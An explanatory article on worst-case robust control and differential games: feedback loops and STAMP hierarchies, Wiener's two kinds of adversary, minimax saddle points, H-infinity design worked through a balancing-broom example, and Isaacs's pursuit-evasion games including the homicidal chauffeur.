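# Worst-case robust control and differential games as models of a controlled process with its own goals

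## What is a controlled process, and what changes if it has goals?

Control theory is the branch of engineering and mathematics that deals with keeping a changing system within limits by measuring it and acting on it. In worst-case robust control, the designer wants those limits to hold even when the surroundings behave as badly as they can within a stated range. Differential games, which come from game theory, describe two or more decision-makers who act continuously on one changing state. For example, a missile and the aircraft it is chasing both act on the distance between them. The two subjects share a lot of mathematics because an engineer can find the worst case by imagining an opponent who is looking for it. H-infinity control, a method for designing feedback controllers, works this way.

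Worst-case robust control usually models an imaginary opponent, treating a disturbance such as a gust of wind as if it were trying to make the controller fail. But some controllers oversee people or systems that make plans, such as a flight crew, a drug company, or an AI agent (an AI model that takes sequences of actions through software tools). Whether mathematics about an imaginary opponent can represent a real one depends on what a controlled process is and what it would mean for one to have goals.

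### The feedback loop

In a heated room, the air is the controlled process, the thing that somebody wants to keep within limits. Control engineers call it the plant. Its state is whatever one needs to know about it now to predict what it will do next, which here is roughly its temperature. The thermostat is the controller. Its control actions are switching a heating element on and off, and a thermometer (the sensor) supplies the feedback. Disturbances are inputs that affect the temperature but that the thermostat does not set, such as sunshine or cold air from an open window.

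The controller's model of the process is harder to see than the other parts of the loop. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, includes it among four conditions for controlling anything: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the state, be able to find out what the state is, and have a model of the process. A thermostat's model holds only the current temperature, the target, and perhaps a rule or two about how temperature changes, whereas air traffic control needs an enormous model. Thomas (2020), in *Introduction to STPA*, labels the process model "beliefs" in diagrams that cover both flight crews and software, though for a thermostat the word means only a stored value.

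Accidents often begin when the controller's model differs from the actual process. In Leveson's account of the Mars Polar Lander, the descent software treated sensor noise as a sign that the spacecraft had landed, and shut down the engines. At Three Mile Island, the operators commanded a valve to move and received a signal that it had, but the signal showed only that power had reached the valve. Because of delays, even a controller with a perfect model can cancel only part of a disturbance. A heater takes time to warm up, a room takes time to respond, and a thermometer may report only at intervals.

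### Loops on top of loops

Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), arranges these loops in a hierarchical control structure. Each layer constrains the one below and receives feedback from it. In a regulated industry, a legislature constrains the regulators, the regulators constrain a company, its managers constrain the operators, and the operators supervise an automated controller that acts on a physical process. In STAMP, an accident is a failure to enforce a safety constraint somewhere in this structure. A broken part may contribute, but the investigator still has to explain why the controls did not prevent the break or contain it.

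The lowest box in a diagram of a control hierarchy is normally passive, meaning that it responds to whatever happens to it and selects nothing. In one of Leveson's cases, the public water supply of Ontario, the federal and provincial governments occupy the upper layers, the local utility is below them, and the wells and water system are at the bottom. The utility adds chlorine to the water, measures how much remains for a quick reading, and analyses samples for a slower, more accurate one. Bacteria may get into the water, but they are not trying to get past the chlorine. The problems Leveson expects at this lowest level include component failures, changes over time, missing inputs and disturbances outside the expected range, all of which could occur in a process with no preferences.

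Higher up the stack, by contrast, every controller in the middle layers is also a controlled process for the layer above, and these layers consist of people and organisations with aims. Leveson notes that operators may ignore safe instructions, and that a drug company maximising its profits will not necessarily serve public health. She also reports that Jens Rasmussen, a researcher in nuclear power safety, found that people adapted to local safety improvements in unpredicted ways that offset them. So STAMP already allows for goals inside a controlled process, but its basic loop has no place for them. A controller's goal in STAMP is the safety constraint it has to enforce, and a rival goal appears only among the reasons why a command was not followed.

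In one of Thomas's control structures, the lowest box is an autonomous vehicle on test rather than a well or a boiler. The structure also includes the vehicle's safety drivers, engineers, test planners and programme managers. The vehicle's software chooses its own manoeuvres, but that alone is no reason to say that the vehicle has goals which compete with those of the test programme. It would help to have a definition that distinguishes choosing actions from having competing goals.

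### What it takes to have goals

The process a thermostat controls can include a tenant in the heated room as well as the room itself. The tenant has goals in the sense of choosing actions for their expected effect on outcomes the tenant favours. The tenant may also model the controller. For example, a tenant who likes a cool room and has noticed that the heating stops when the thermometer reads 20 degrees can put a lamp next to the thermometer to make the heating stop sooner.

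We can roughly test whether a process meets this definition by changing what an action leads to and seeing whether the action changes. If opening the window no longer cooled the room, a tenant who wanted it cooler would try something else. The wind would keep blowing at the window, so it fails the test. A thermostat also fails, because it keeps signaling for heat after someone disconnects the heater.

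This definition is narrower than an older one. In 1943, Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and animals), published a paper with colleagues that defined behaviour as purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to attaining a goal. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Najafi and Galison, 2003), an interview about Wiener's war work, recounts the philosopher Richard Taylor's objection that this definition excluded nothing. Taylor asked whether a clock that runs for years and breaks down at midnight on New Year's Eve had that as its purpose, and he asked the same about a brick that falls off a building and kills a passer-by. Wiener called even a loaded roulette wheel purposeful, though he added that the wheel is passive while a guided missile is active. The narrower definition excludes the clock and the brick because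 neither would have done anything different if the consequences had been different.

The narrower definition still does not require consciousness. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* describes an argument from Wiener's book *God and Golem, Inc* that a creature can beat its creator at a game if all the legal moves are knowable, an unambiguous criterion scores moves as better or worse, and the creature can adjust its moves, even mechanically, to score higher. The first condition is easy to meet in draughts and much harder to meet elsewhere.

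How far the process's goals conflict with the controller's is a separate question. An indifferent tenant cools the room by airing it at eight every morning, whatever the heating is doing. Nothing the thermostat does will change this habit, so a designer can treat the open window like the weather. A partly opposed tenant wants 17 degrees where the landlord has set 20, and opens the window to get it, but both want to keep the pipes from freezing. A wholly opposed tenant counts every degree of error as a gain. Such tenants are rare, but mathematical models often assume total opposition because it is the easiest kind to analyse.

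### Wiener's two devils

Wiener encountered the problem during the Second World War. On 20 September 1940, with Britain under constant air attack, he wrote to Vannevar Bush, the head of American war research, to offer his services (Galison, 1994, *The Ontology of the Enemy*). His offer led to a device for aiming anti-aircraft guns.

A shell could take 20 seconds to reach an aircraft, so a gunner who aimed at the aircraft's present position would miss. If the pilot weaved, a gunner who assumed a straight course would miss too. Wiener's anti-aircraft predictor tracked the aircraft by radar for tens of seconds, described its motion statistically, and used that description to predict where it would be when the shell arrived. The predictor began each run with no data because, as Najafi and Galison report, the record of one pilot was of little use for predicting another. Wiener treated pilot and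 aircraft together as a single servomechanism, a self-correcting device like a thermostat. If the aircraft rocked from side to side every two seconds, the calculation was the same whether the pilot, the airframe or the wind caused it.

Officials who saw the machine found its predictions uncanny, but it never worked more than a couple of seconds ahead. Wiener's contract was not renewed because the work did not look practical enough, according to *The mathematical management of uncertainty in Britain and America*.

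The pilot in this story had goals, including making the gunner miss, but the predictor did not represent them. It relied on the pilot's habits lasting another 20 seconds, which is reasonable enough if he knows nothing about the machine. A pilot who knew that the guns were aimed by extrapolating his habits could deliberately form a habit and then break it.

Wiener later gave the two kinds of adversary theological names. The Augustinian devil is disorder, with no intention behind it. It may be very hard to understand, but it does not change its ways to confuse someone who has understood it. Nature is the standard example. The Manichaean devil is a power in its own right that wants to win. It bluffs, keeps its policy secret, and changes the policy when it suspects discovery. Najafi and Galison describe the Augustinian devil as an enemy who calculates but cannot change the rules, whereas Wiener's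 version need not calculate at all.

Wiener observed that a physicist can tolerate any number of bad days, because nature will not discover the physicist's methods and change its own in response. A chess player who makes one mistake may lose to an alert opponent, so a chess player's results depend on their worst moments, whereas a physicist's depend on their best. A controller facing a Manichaean process is in the chess player's position. This is the basic reason to want a worst-case guarantee, which is an outcome the controller can secure against every opposing action in a stated set (the admissible set).

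The two devils do not correspond exactly to the three tenants, because the devils differ in whether they change tactics in response to the controller, while the tenants differ in what they want. For example, a tenant who only wants to change the temperature by three degrees might still use a Manichaean trick such as putting a lamp beside the thermometer.

### Minimax, maximin and the saddle point

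The wholly opposed tenant is a player in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. Suppose the thermostat has a gentle and a strong setting, and the tenant can leave the window shut or open it. The table gives the error after an hour, in degrees above or below the target. The thermostat's owner wants a small error and the tenant wants a large one.

| | Window shut | Window open |
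|---|---|---|
| **Gentle heating** | 1 | 5 |
| **Strong heating** | 2 | 3 |

With gentle heating, the tenant can cause an error of up to 5, and with strong heating, up to 3. Strong heating has the smaller maximum, so it is the owner's minimax choice and guarantees an error of at most 3 whatever the tenant does with the window. With the window shut, the owner can reduce the error to 1, and with it open, only to 3. Opening the window has the larger minimum, so it is the tenant's maximin choice and guarantees an error of at least 3.

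The two numbers are equal, so strong heating with an open window is a saddle point, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by departing alone. The entry is the highest in its row and the lowest in its column, just as the middle of a saddle is a high point in one direction and a low point in the other. The owner gains nothing by keeping the heating setting secret, because the tenant can't exploit knowing it.

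The guarantee can come with a larger average error. If the window opens only by chance, one hour in ten, the average error is 1.4 degrees with gentle heating and 2.1 with strong heating. Gentle heating remains better on average until the window is open more than a third of the time. An owner who plays minimax against the weather therefore accepts a worse room on most days to guard against an opponent who does not exist. If the tenant's goals only partly conflict with the owner's, the table is incomplete, because each cell needs a second number for how much the tenant values that outcome. The limit of 3 degrees still holds, because it depends only on which actions are available to the tenant, but it may be a poor forecast of the tenant's behavior.

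Some tables have no saddle point in plain choices. Suppose that strong heating in a closed room overshoots by 4 degrees instead of 2. The minimax is now 4, but the maximin is still 3. If the owner picks strong heating, the tenant shuts the window. The owner then prefers gentle heating, so the tenant opens the window, the owner goes back to strong heating, and the cycle repeats. The error now depends on who sees the other's choice before acting. A tenant who sees the heating setting first can secure an error of 4, while an owner who sees the window first can hold it to 3.

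Both can do better than that by choosing at random. If the owner uses gentle heating one time in five, the average error is 3.4 degrees whether the window is open or shut. If the tenant shuts the window two times in five, the average is 3.4 degrees under either heating setting. John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, proved in 1928 that the best averages the two players can guarantee are always equal in this way when each has finitely many options and may randomise. The owner can publish the odds, as long as the tenant does not see each evening's draw before choosing. On an unlucky evening, the error will still be 5 degrees. Bluffing in poker, the game Wiener had his Manichaean devil play, works on the same principle. A player who sometimes bluffs keeps opponents from assuming that every high bet means a strong hand.

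## How does H-infinity control turn a disturbance into an opponent?

Wiener's predictor needed a statistical description of the pilot's motion before it could aim. For decades after the war, the best-developed methods of controller design also required such a description. An engineer first described the disturbance by its spectrum (its average strength at each frequency) and then calculated the controller with the smallest average squared error. George Zames, a Canadian control theorist who had written his doctorate under Wiener, tried to manage without that description, and H-infinity control grew out of his attempt.

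### A disturbance with no known spectrum

Zames (1981), in *Feedback and Optimal Sensitivity*, noted that the standard methods assumed the disturbance was either one signal with a known spectrum or one random process with known statistics. In many practical problems, the engineer knows only that the disturbance belongs to some set. His example came from audio design, where the unwanted signal is often a narrow band somewhere between 20 and 20,000 hertz. A controller tuned for noise spread over the whole range may do badly against a whistle at one pitch.

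Working engineers usually handled such sets of disturbances with empirical rules. Zames thought nobody had stated clearly what the rules were for. He set out to recast them as an optimisation problem, in which the designer makes the process as insensitive as possible to every disturbance in the set at once. He treated ignorance about the process similarly. The true process might be anywhere in a "ball" of possible processes around the engineer's best guess, and Zames showed that this uncertainty reduces what feedback can achieve.

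### Energy, gain and gamma

Comparing disturbances requires a measure of their size, which is the square root of the signal's energy. The energy is the square of the signal added up over time, ∫w² dt, so a push of strength 2 that lasts three seconds has energy 12. The term comes from physics, but this energy need not be in joules.

The designer also has to say which quantities should stay small. Here they are the deviation of the process from its target, x, and the control action, u, because effort costs something too. Together they form the output, with energy ∫(x² + u²) dt. Now start the process at rest, apply a disturbance w, and divide the size of the output by the size of the disturbance. The H-infinity norm is the largest value this ratio can take over all disturbances of finite energy. (Strictly, it is the least upper bound, since there may be no single disturbance that reaches it.)

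Kwakernaak (1993), in *Robust Control and H∞-Optimization*, explains that the H-infinity norm is also the highest peak of the system's frequency response, so the worst disturbance is a sine wave at the frequency that the system amplifies most. Suppose a system halves disturbances at every frequency except at a narrow resonance, where it triples them. The resonance barely changes the average over frequencies, but the H-infinity norm is 3. The name refers to a space of functions that the mathematician G. H. Hardy introduced.

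The attenuation level, γ (gamma), is the largest ratio of output size to disturbance size that the designer will accept. A controller that meets γ = 2 keeps the output at no more than twice the size of the disturbance, or four times its energy. Finding the smallest achievable γ in one step is difficult, so engineers pick a value, check whether any controller meets it, and then try a lower or higher one.

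Kwakernaak warns that minimising the unweighted peak of the response is a poor way to design a controller. Every physical process stops responding at high enough frequencies, so feedback can't reduce disturbances there, and the peak then doesn't measure how well the controller performs at low frequencies. Designers therefore multiply the response by a weight that is large at the frequencies they care about. Their choice of weight determines the frequencies at which the imagined opponent is strong or weak.

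### A price instead of a limit

The requirement that a controller meet level γ reads, for every disturbance and starting from rest:

∫(x² + u²) dt ≤ γ² ∫w² dt

Moving everything to one side gives

∫(x² + u² − γ²w²) dt ≤ 0

If this inequality holds for the disturbance that makes the left side largest, it holds for every disturbance. So the designer can treat the problem as a zero-sum game in which an imagined opponent chooses w to maximise the integral and the controller chooses u to minimise it. *Linear Quadratic Zero-Sum Two-Person Differential Games* (Bernhard, 2015) summarises the version of the theory that Bernhard developed with the control theorist Tamer Başar. In that version, some controller can keep the norm at or below γ if and only if the smallest worst-case value of the integral that a controller can achieve is zero or less.

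The opponent can choose a disturbance of any size, but the game subtracts γ² from its payoff for each unit of disturbance energy. Under this soft constraint, a disturbance benefits the opponent only if it does more damage than the penalty. When γ is large, the opponent does little, and it becomes more aggressive as γ falls.

The penalty on the disturbance cannot be lowered indefinitely. The processes in this theory are linear, so doubling the disturbance doubles its effects and quadruples every term in the integral. If some disturbance gave the opponent a payoff of 1 against a given controller, starting from rest, the same disturbance at ten times the strength would give a payoff of 100, and the payoff could grow without limit. The opponent's best result from rest is therefore either zero or infinite, and the lowest workable γ lies on the border between the two cases.

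### One process, worked through

Take a process whose deviation grows by itself, roughly as the lean of a broom balanced on someone's palm does:

x' = x + u + w

Here x' is the rate at which x changes, u is the hand's correction, and w is a draught. If u and w are both zero, the deviation grows by a factor of about 2.7 per unit of time.

Suppose the game starts from some deviation x. Doubling x quadruples everything at stake, so the value of the game should be x² multiplied by a constant. Call the constant P. As the process moves, Px² changes at the rate 2Px(x + u + w). Adding this rate to the running payoff x² + u² − γ²w² and collecting terms gives

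(u + Px)² − γ²(w − Px/γ²)² − [(1 − 1/γ²)P² − 2P − 1]x²

The bracket contains neither u nor w, and the designer can choose P to make it vanish:

(1 − 1/γ²)P² − 2P − 1 = 0

This is the Riccati condition. Two squares remain, one affected only by the controller and the other only by the opponent. The controller does best to make its square zero with u = −Px. The other square counts against the opponent, so the opponent also does best to make it zero, with w = Px/γ². Neither choice affects the other square, so the pair is a saddle point, with one qualification about very long games discussed below.

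The guarantee follows from the same expression. If the controller uses u = −Px and P is positive, the integral can't exceed P times the square of the starting deviation, whatever w is. If the system starts from rest, the integral can't exceed zero, which is the original requirement.

For γ = 2, the condition is 0.75P² − 2P − 1 = 0, and its positive solution is P = 3.10. The controller pushes back with 3.10 times the deviation, and the opponent pushes the broom further over with 0.77 times the deviation, about a quarter as hard. If the game starts at x = 1, the deviation adds 0.38 to the total and the control effort adds 3.63. The opponent uses 0.23 units of energy, which are weighted by γ² = 4 and subtract 0.91. The total is 3.10, equal to P as expected. Without the opponent, the same controller would produce a total of 2.53.

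| | No opponent | γ = 2 | γ = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Controller's gain, P** | 2.41 | 3.10 | 12.0 |
| **Worst disturbance** | none | 0.77x | 9.92x |
| **Cost from x = 1 on a calm day** | 2.41 | 2.53 | 6.59 |
| **Largest actual ratio of output to disturbance** | 1.85 | 1.55 | 1.09 |

The first column shows the limit as γ grows without bound, where the penalty on the disturbance is so large that the opponent's best choice is to do nothing. The condition becomes P² − 2P − 1 = 0, and its positive solution, 2.41, is the gain of the ordinary controller that minimises x² + u² when there is no disturbance. At γ = 2, the total of x² + u² without a disturbance is only about 5 per cent higher than with the ordinary controller, and the worst ratio falls from 1.85 to 1.55. At γ = 1.1, that total is almost three times as high, and the controller responds to a small lean with a very hard push. The game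 penalises effort but sets no limit on it, so the calculation doesn't check whether a hand could push that hard.

The last row also shows that a designer who wanted only a ratio of 2 could have kept the ordinary controller, which already achieves 1.85. Many controllers may meet a given level, and solving the game gives one of them. In this example, the worst case for the ratio is a long, almost steady push. Against a steady draught of strength 1, the controller designed for γ = 2 lets the broom settle at a lean of 0.48 and holds it there with an effort of 1.48, for a combined size of 1.55.

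At γ = 1 the P² term disappears and P is −0.5. For lower γ, the solutions are either negative or not real. A negative P can't be the value of this game, because the opponent could do nothing and leave the controller with a cost of at least zero.

The limit of 1 also has a direct explanation. Suppose the draught starts at strength 1 and dies away as e^(−t), so that its energy is 0.5. Because the lean grows by itself, an early push does more harm than an equal push later. To bring the broom to rest, the hand's pushes must therefore cancel the draught's when each push is weighted by e^(−t). The hand uses the least energy if it matches the draught with an equal and opposite push at every moment, which also takes 0.5. No controller can use less, so the output can never be smaller than this disturbance.

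### From one number to a matrix

A real aircraft or chemical plant has many state variables, and x, u and w become lists of numbers. Write the process as x' = Ax + Bu + Dw, where the matrices A, B and D describe how the state, the control and the disturbance affect it. If the matrix Q sets the weight on each deviation, the Riccati condition becomes

AᵀP + PA − PBBᵀP + γ⁻²PDDᵀP + Q = 0

P is now a matrix too. The third term comes from the controller and the fourth from the opponent, and they have opposite signs. Yu-Chi Ho, Arthur Bryson and Sheldon Baron had studied linear-quadratic games like this in 1965 as a simplified model of pursuit.

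Connecting that mathematics with Zames's problem took most of the 1980s. A 1984 procedure solved the general problem in principle, but it involved several Riccati equations of increasing size and tended to produce very complicated controllers. Doyle, Glover, Khargonekar and Francis (1989), in *State-Space Solutions to Standard H2 and H∞ Control Problems*, reduced the solution to two Riccati equations, one for choosing the control and one for estimating the state from incomplete measurements. A controller that keeps the norm below γ exists exactly when both equations have suitable solutions that together satisfy a further bound involving γ². The resulting controller needs no more state variables than the process and its weights have.

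Doyle and colleagues point out that the disturbance and the control can be viewed as the strategies of opposing players. They also note that the H-infinity controller, unlike the ordinary controller from the older average-case design, depends on where the disturbance enters the process. If draughts struck the broom twice as hard, so that x' = x + u + 2w, the ordinary gain would still be 2.41, but the limit on γ would rise from 1 to 2, so a designer could no longer specify a ratio of 2.

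The formulation has barely changed since. *Critic-Free Policy Iteration for Continuous-Time Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses the same payoff and the same kind of Riccati equation, and addresses how to find the two players' rules when the process matrices are unknown.

The best controller can change when the opponent faces a hard limit on energy instead of a penalty for using it. Mannini, Hespanha and Rawlings (2025), in *Disturbance Attenuation for Linear Systems*, set a fixed limit and let the opponent move second, knowing the control. When the process starts near rest, the H-infinity controller is still the best one. When it starts far away, the best controller is nonlinear, and for very large deviations it approaches the ordinary controller that ignores disturbances. A fixed limit matters less as the initial deviation grows, so it works like a penalty that rises with the distance from the target.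 Mannini and colleagues also report earlier work by Garry Didinsky and Başar, who found starting states from which the players have to randomise, as the thermostat's owner and the tenant did when their table had no saddle point.

### When the disturbance is the engineer's own mistake

So far w has been something external, like a draught, but it can also stand for error in the process model. Suppose the deviation x grows at the rate 1.3x, but the engineer believes the rate is x. The true process then behaves exactly like the model with an added disturbance w = 0.3x. This disturbance is part of a feedback loop, because it depends on x and also changes x.

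The small-gain theorem, which Zames proved in the 1960s, guarantees that such a loop of two stable systems is itself stable if the product of their gains is below 1. This is because a signal then shrinks on each lap around the loop. If each lap shrinks it to at most 0.8 of its previous size, the laps add up to no more than 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 times the original signal, whereas the sum has no limit if each lap enlarges it.

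A controller that holds the ratio to 2 therefore tolerates any modelling error whose gain is below one half. The error can be nonlinear or involve dynamics missing from the model. The engineer needs only a bound on how strongly it responds to x and u. The controller designed for γ = 2 has an actual ratio of 1.55, so it tolerates error gains up to 0.64.

This figure is exact for the whole class of errors that the theorem covers, but it is too cautious for many individual errors, and sometimes far too cautious. If only the growth rate is wrong, the controller keeps the broom up until the rate reaches 3.10, an error of 2.10. But if the growth rate is 1.2 and the hand delivers only 39 per cent of the intended push, the combined error has a gain of 0.64 and the loop is at the edge of instability.

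Kwakernaak calls this conservativeness and considers it a serious handicap. If a single parameter varies a lot, a bound wide enough to cover its variation also allows many errors that could never occur, so a sound design may fail the test. If a process is stable by itself and stays stable under every error considered, the most robust controller does nothing, so maximising robustness alone can produce a useless answer.

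### An opponent who also picks the process

Small gain keeps the loop stable, but engineers usually also want a guaranteed level of performance. de Souza, Shaked and Fu (1995), in *Robust H∞ Tracking*, note that the standard H-infinity solution does not provide this guarantee when the process parameters may lie anywhere in a given region. They therefore let nature choose the parameters as well as the starting state, the disturbance and the measurement noise.

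A saddle point of this larger game is hard to find, so de Souza and colleagues solve a different game. They convert the parameter error into additional disturbances, much as the wrong growth rate became w = 0.3x above, and penalize the opponent for the energy of those disturbances. The new opponent can do everything the old one could and more, so any performance level the controller guarantees in the new game also holds in the original. However, the controller may be guarding against combinations of disturbances that no parameter values could produce.

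This approach allows the parameters to vary over time, but if they are unknown and constant, a controller can do better by learning them. *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal* (2026) analyses a process that moves in steps. The next deviation is a times the present one, plus the control and a disturbance between −1 and 1. The constant a may lie anywhere from −Δ to Δ. A fixed rule u = −kx multiplies the deviation x by a − k at each step, so the process is stable only if a − k is between −1 and 1. Once Δ reaches 1, no single k works for every a. If Δ is 3, for example, k = 3 is ideal when a = 3 but multiplies the deviation by −6 when a = −3.

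The controller has to use the history of the process. After each step it can subtract its own control from the new deviation, which leaves a times the old deviation plus a disturbance of at most 1 in either direction. If the old deviation was 10, this confines a to an interval of width 0.2. If it was 1, the interval has width 2. A controller that keeps the process very close to its target therefore learns little about a, and the opponent can use small disturbances to conceal its value.

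*Minimax Adaptive Control for a Finite Set of Linear Systems* (2020) addresses the same tension when the opponent picks one process from a finite list. The best controller has to balance exploration, disturbing the process a little to find out which one it is, against exploitation, using what it already knows to keep the error down. The paper traces the approach to work by Didinsky and Başar in 1994. Kjellqvist and Rantzer (2024), in *Output Feedback Minimax Adaptive Control*, extend it to controllers with only partial measurements. Their opponent is penalized for disturbances, as in the basic game, but also chooses the parameters. If the controller can keep the worst case finite, the small-gain theorem also covers true processes that differ slightly from the models on the list.

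### What kind of opponent is this?

Kwakernaak describes the game as one between the designer and nature, though nature isn't trying to make the controller fail. The designer imagines an opponent to help calculate a controller. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), a paper on AI agents that uses H-infinity control as a simplified mathematical setting, calls the game "auxiliary" for this reason. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Control* (2026) considers several real decision-makers who act on one process. If one of them adopts pure H-infinity control, it treats the others' inputs as an unrestricted disturbance with a penalty on its energy and doesn't take their actual policies into account.

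The worst disturbance in the broom example, w = 0.77x, is a feedback rule like the controller's own, and both rules use the same P. Once the designer has calculated it, the opponent's rule is as fixed as a thermostat's, though the opponent might seem to have goals because the rule maximises something. If the controller switches off, the deviation grows without limit and the disturbance keeps pushing in proportion to it. At every instant the opponent does x² of damage but incurs a penalty of 2.40x², so its losses are unbounded. An opponent that wanted to win would stop pushing, because the broom is already falling and each moment of the fall would count as a gain.

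More generally, Bernhard states that in a game with no end date, the value may be correct even though the disturbance rule is not an equilibrium strategy. The broom's saddle point holds only if the controller must bring the deviation back to zero. The guarantee for u = −Px does not depend on the disturbance following the rule, because it covers every disturbance of finite energy.

Everything the opponent appears to want comes from the designer. Suppose the designer makes leaning matter four times as much by replacing x² with 4x² in the cost, and leaves γ at 2. P rises from 3.10 to exactly 4, and the worst disturbance goes from 0.77x to x. The opponent now pushes almost a third harder at any given lean, although the draught has not changed.

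## How do pursuit-evasion games model two opposed agents?

In a pursuit-evasion game, one agent tries to catch another, and each has physical limits on how it can move. The opponent in H-infinity control, by contrast, is a signal that enters the process at points the designer chooses. It has no position or top speed, and no event counts as a win for it. Rufus Isaacs, an American mathematician, developed the theory of pursuit-evasion games in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation that then worked mostly on military problems for the US Air Force.

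### A question about missiles

Isaacs worked on guided missiles before joining RAND in 1948. *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, a biography in the MacTutor history of mathematics archive, quotes his memories of RAND discussions about how a missile should chase an aircraft. Somebody would propose a collision course, and then somebody would think of a turn the aircraft could make so that the missile missed. A proposal to keep the aircraft at a constant bearing met the same objection. Isaacs concluded that nobody could find the best way to pursue without also looking for the best way to evade.

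Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit* (1951), included a driver trying to run down a pedestrian in a large parking lot, and a police car that may not turn left or make a U-turn as it chases a fugitive through a street grid. His colleagues were enthusiastic at first, but then told him that the work was too hard, was not rigorous, or lacked a proof that solutions exist. A journal rejected it. In *Differential Games II* (1954), Isaacs examined how to define a differential game mathematically. He left RAND that year without the long-term support he had wanted. The first four chapters of his 1965 book, *Differential Games*, are revised RAND reports.

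The preface to Isaacs' *Differential Games*, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, describes control theory as largely a special case of differential games, with one player. H-infinity control later started from a control problem and added a second player. The players need not be enemies. Isaacs noted that two aircraft trying to avoid a collision obey the same mathematical principles, except that both maximise.

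### The ingredients of a game

To define a differential game, the designer has to specify five things:

- The joint state contains whatever one needs to know about both players to predict what can happen next, such as their positions and speeds.
- The dynamics give the rate at which the joint state changes for each pair of actions.
- Each player has an action set, such as all directions of travel or all steering angles up to a limit.
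- The payoff is a number that one player wants to make small and the other wants to make large.
- The end condition determines when play stops.

Bui, Monckton and Chen (2025), in *Reach-Avoid Differential game with Reachability Analysis for UAVs*, model a game between an attacking drone and a defending one. The attacker wins if it reaches a target region or if the defender hits an obstacle. The defender wins if it gets within a set distance of the attacker outside the target, or if the attacker hits an obstacle. They deliberately let the attacker change its velocity instantly, which no real drone can do, so that a guarantee against the modeled attacker also covers a real one.

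Isaacs calls a pursuit-evasion game a game of degree when the players compete over the size of a payoff, such as the time to capture, and a game of kind when they compete over whether an event, such as capture, happens at all.

### The Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation

The joint state x of the pursuer and evader changes according to x' = f(x, u, v), where the pursuer chooses u and the evader chooses v. The pursuer tries to minimize the time until capture, and the evader tries to maximize it. V(x) is the time until capture from state x if both play optimally.

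Now consider a very short interval dt. When it is over, dt has passed and the state has moved to x + f dt, from which the remaining time is V(x + f dt). So

V(x) = min over u, max over v of [dt + V(x + f dt)]

Isaacs called this kind of argument the tenet of transition. For a short enough interval, V(x + f dt) is close to V(x) + ∇V·f dt, where ∇V (the gradient) lists how much V changes per unit of change in each state variable. Subtracting V(x) from both sides and dividing by dt leaves

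min over u, max over v of [1 + ∇V·f(x, u, v)] = 0

This is the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation for a game about capture time. The 1 is the rate at which time passes, and ∇V·f is the rate at which the players' actions change the time remaining. Under best play, the remaining time falls by one second per second. The boundary condition is that V is zero at capture. For other payoffs, the running payoff replaces the 1. If the game has a fixed deadline, V also depends on time, and the equation gains a term ∂V/∂t. With the running payoff x² + u² − γ²w² and V = Px², the equation becomes the Riccati condition from the broom example.

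If the pursuer always uses the minimising action, the expression in brackets can't exceed zero, whatever the evader does. V then falls at least as fast as time passes, so capture takes no longer than the initial value of V. This argument requires V to change smoothly as the state changes. The mathematician Lamberto Cesari observed in his review of the book that Isaacs assumed smoothness where he needed it. In some games V jumps, so the argument doesn't cover them.

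### Simple pursuit in the plane

A pursuer with speed 2 chases an evader with speed 1 on an open plane, starting 10 units away. Both can change direction instantly, and capture occurs when they are at the same point. Only the distance between them, r, affects how long the chase will last.

The natural guess for V is the distance divided by the difference in speeds, which here is r. The pursuer can reduce r at a rate of at most 2 by running straight at the evader, and the evader can increase it at a rate of at most 1 by running straight away, so the sum in the equation is 1 − 2 + 1 = 0, as required. From a distance of 10, capture therefore takes at most 10 time units. It takes that long only if the evader runs directly away, in which case the pursuer covers 20 units and the evader 10.

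An evader who does anything else is caught sooner. The table gives capture times for a pursuer who always runs straight at the evader and for one who knows the evader's fixed direction and heads for the best meeting point.

| Evader's choice | Pursuer runs at the evader | Pursuer runs to the meeting point |
|---|---|---|
| **Straight away** | 10 | 10 |
| **Sideways** | 6.67 | 5.77 |
| **Stand still** | 5 | 5 |
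| **Towards the pursuer** | 3.33 | 3.33 |

The possible meeting points lie on a circle that bears the name of the Greek geometer Apollonius. The evader can reach a point first if it is less than half as far from the evader as from the pursuer. On the line through both players, the boundary has one point 3.33 in front of the evader and 6.67 from the pursuer, and another 10 behind the evader and 20 from the pursuer. The midpoint is 3.33 behind the evader, and each end is 6.67 from it. For points off the line, put the pursuer at (0, 0) and the evader at (10, 0). The boundary is then

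x² + y² = 4[(x − 10)² + y²]

which rearranges to (x − 13.33)² + y² = 44.4, a circle of radius 6.67 centred 3.33 behind the evader. The evader can reach exactly the points inside it before the pursuer can.

The circle matters when the evader wants to reach a particular place. If a hut is 8 units directly behind the evader, the evader reaches it in 8 time units and escapes, because the pursuer needs 9. If the hut is 8 units to the side, it lies outside the circle, and the pursuer can reach it in 6.4 time units while the evader still needs 8. If the pursuer always heads for the evader's current position, an evader running sideways gets 6.67 units before being caught. This is beyond the circle's edge at 5.77, but only because the pursuer wastes distance on a curved path.

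Bui and colleagues point out that this sort of geometry works when the players' best paths are straight lines. Real aircraft can't change direction instantly, so the best path depends on how sharply each one can turn.

### The homicidal chauffeur

In Isaacs's most famous game, a car chases a slower but more manoeuvrable pedestrian across an unlimited plane. The car has a minimum turning radius, while the pedestrian can change direction instantly. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) says that the game served as a publishable stand-in for military applications.

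Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game*, use the car's speed and turning radius as the units, so both are 1. The pedestrian's speed is μ, which is less than 1, and capture means coming within a distance l of the car. Seen from the driver's seat, the pedestrian is y units ahead and x units to the right, and these change as

x' = −yu + μ sin ψ

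y' = xu − 1 + μ cos ψ

Here u is the steering, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and ψ is the pedestrian's heading relative to the car's. The −1 in the second line comes from the car's forward motion. The terms with u appear because the pedestrian's position rotates relative to the car when the car turns.

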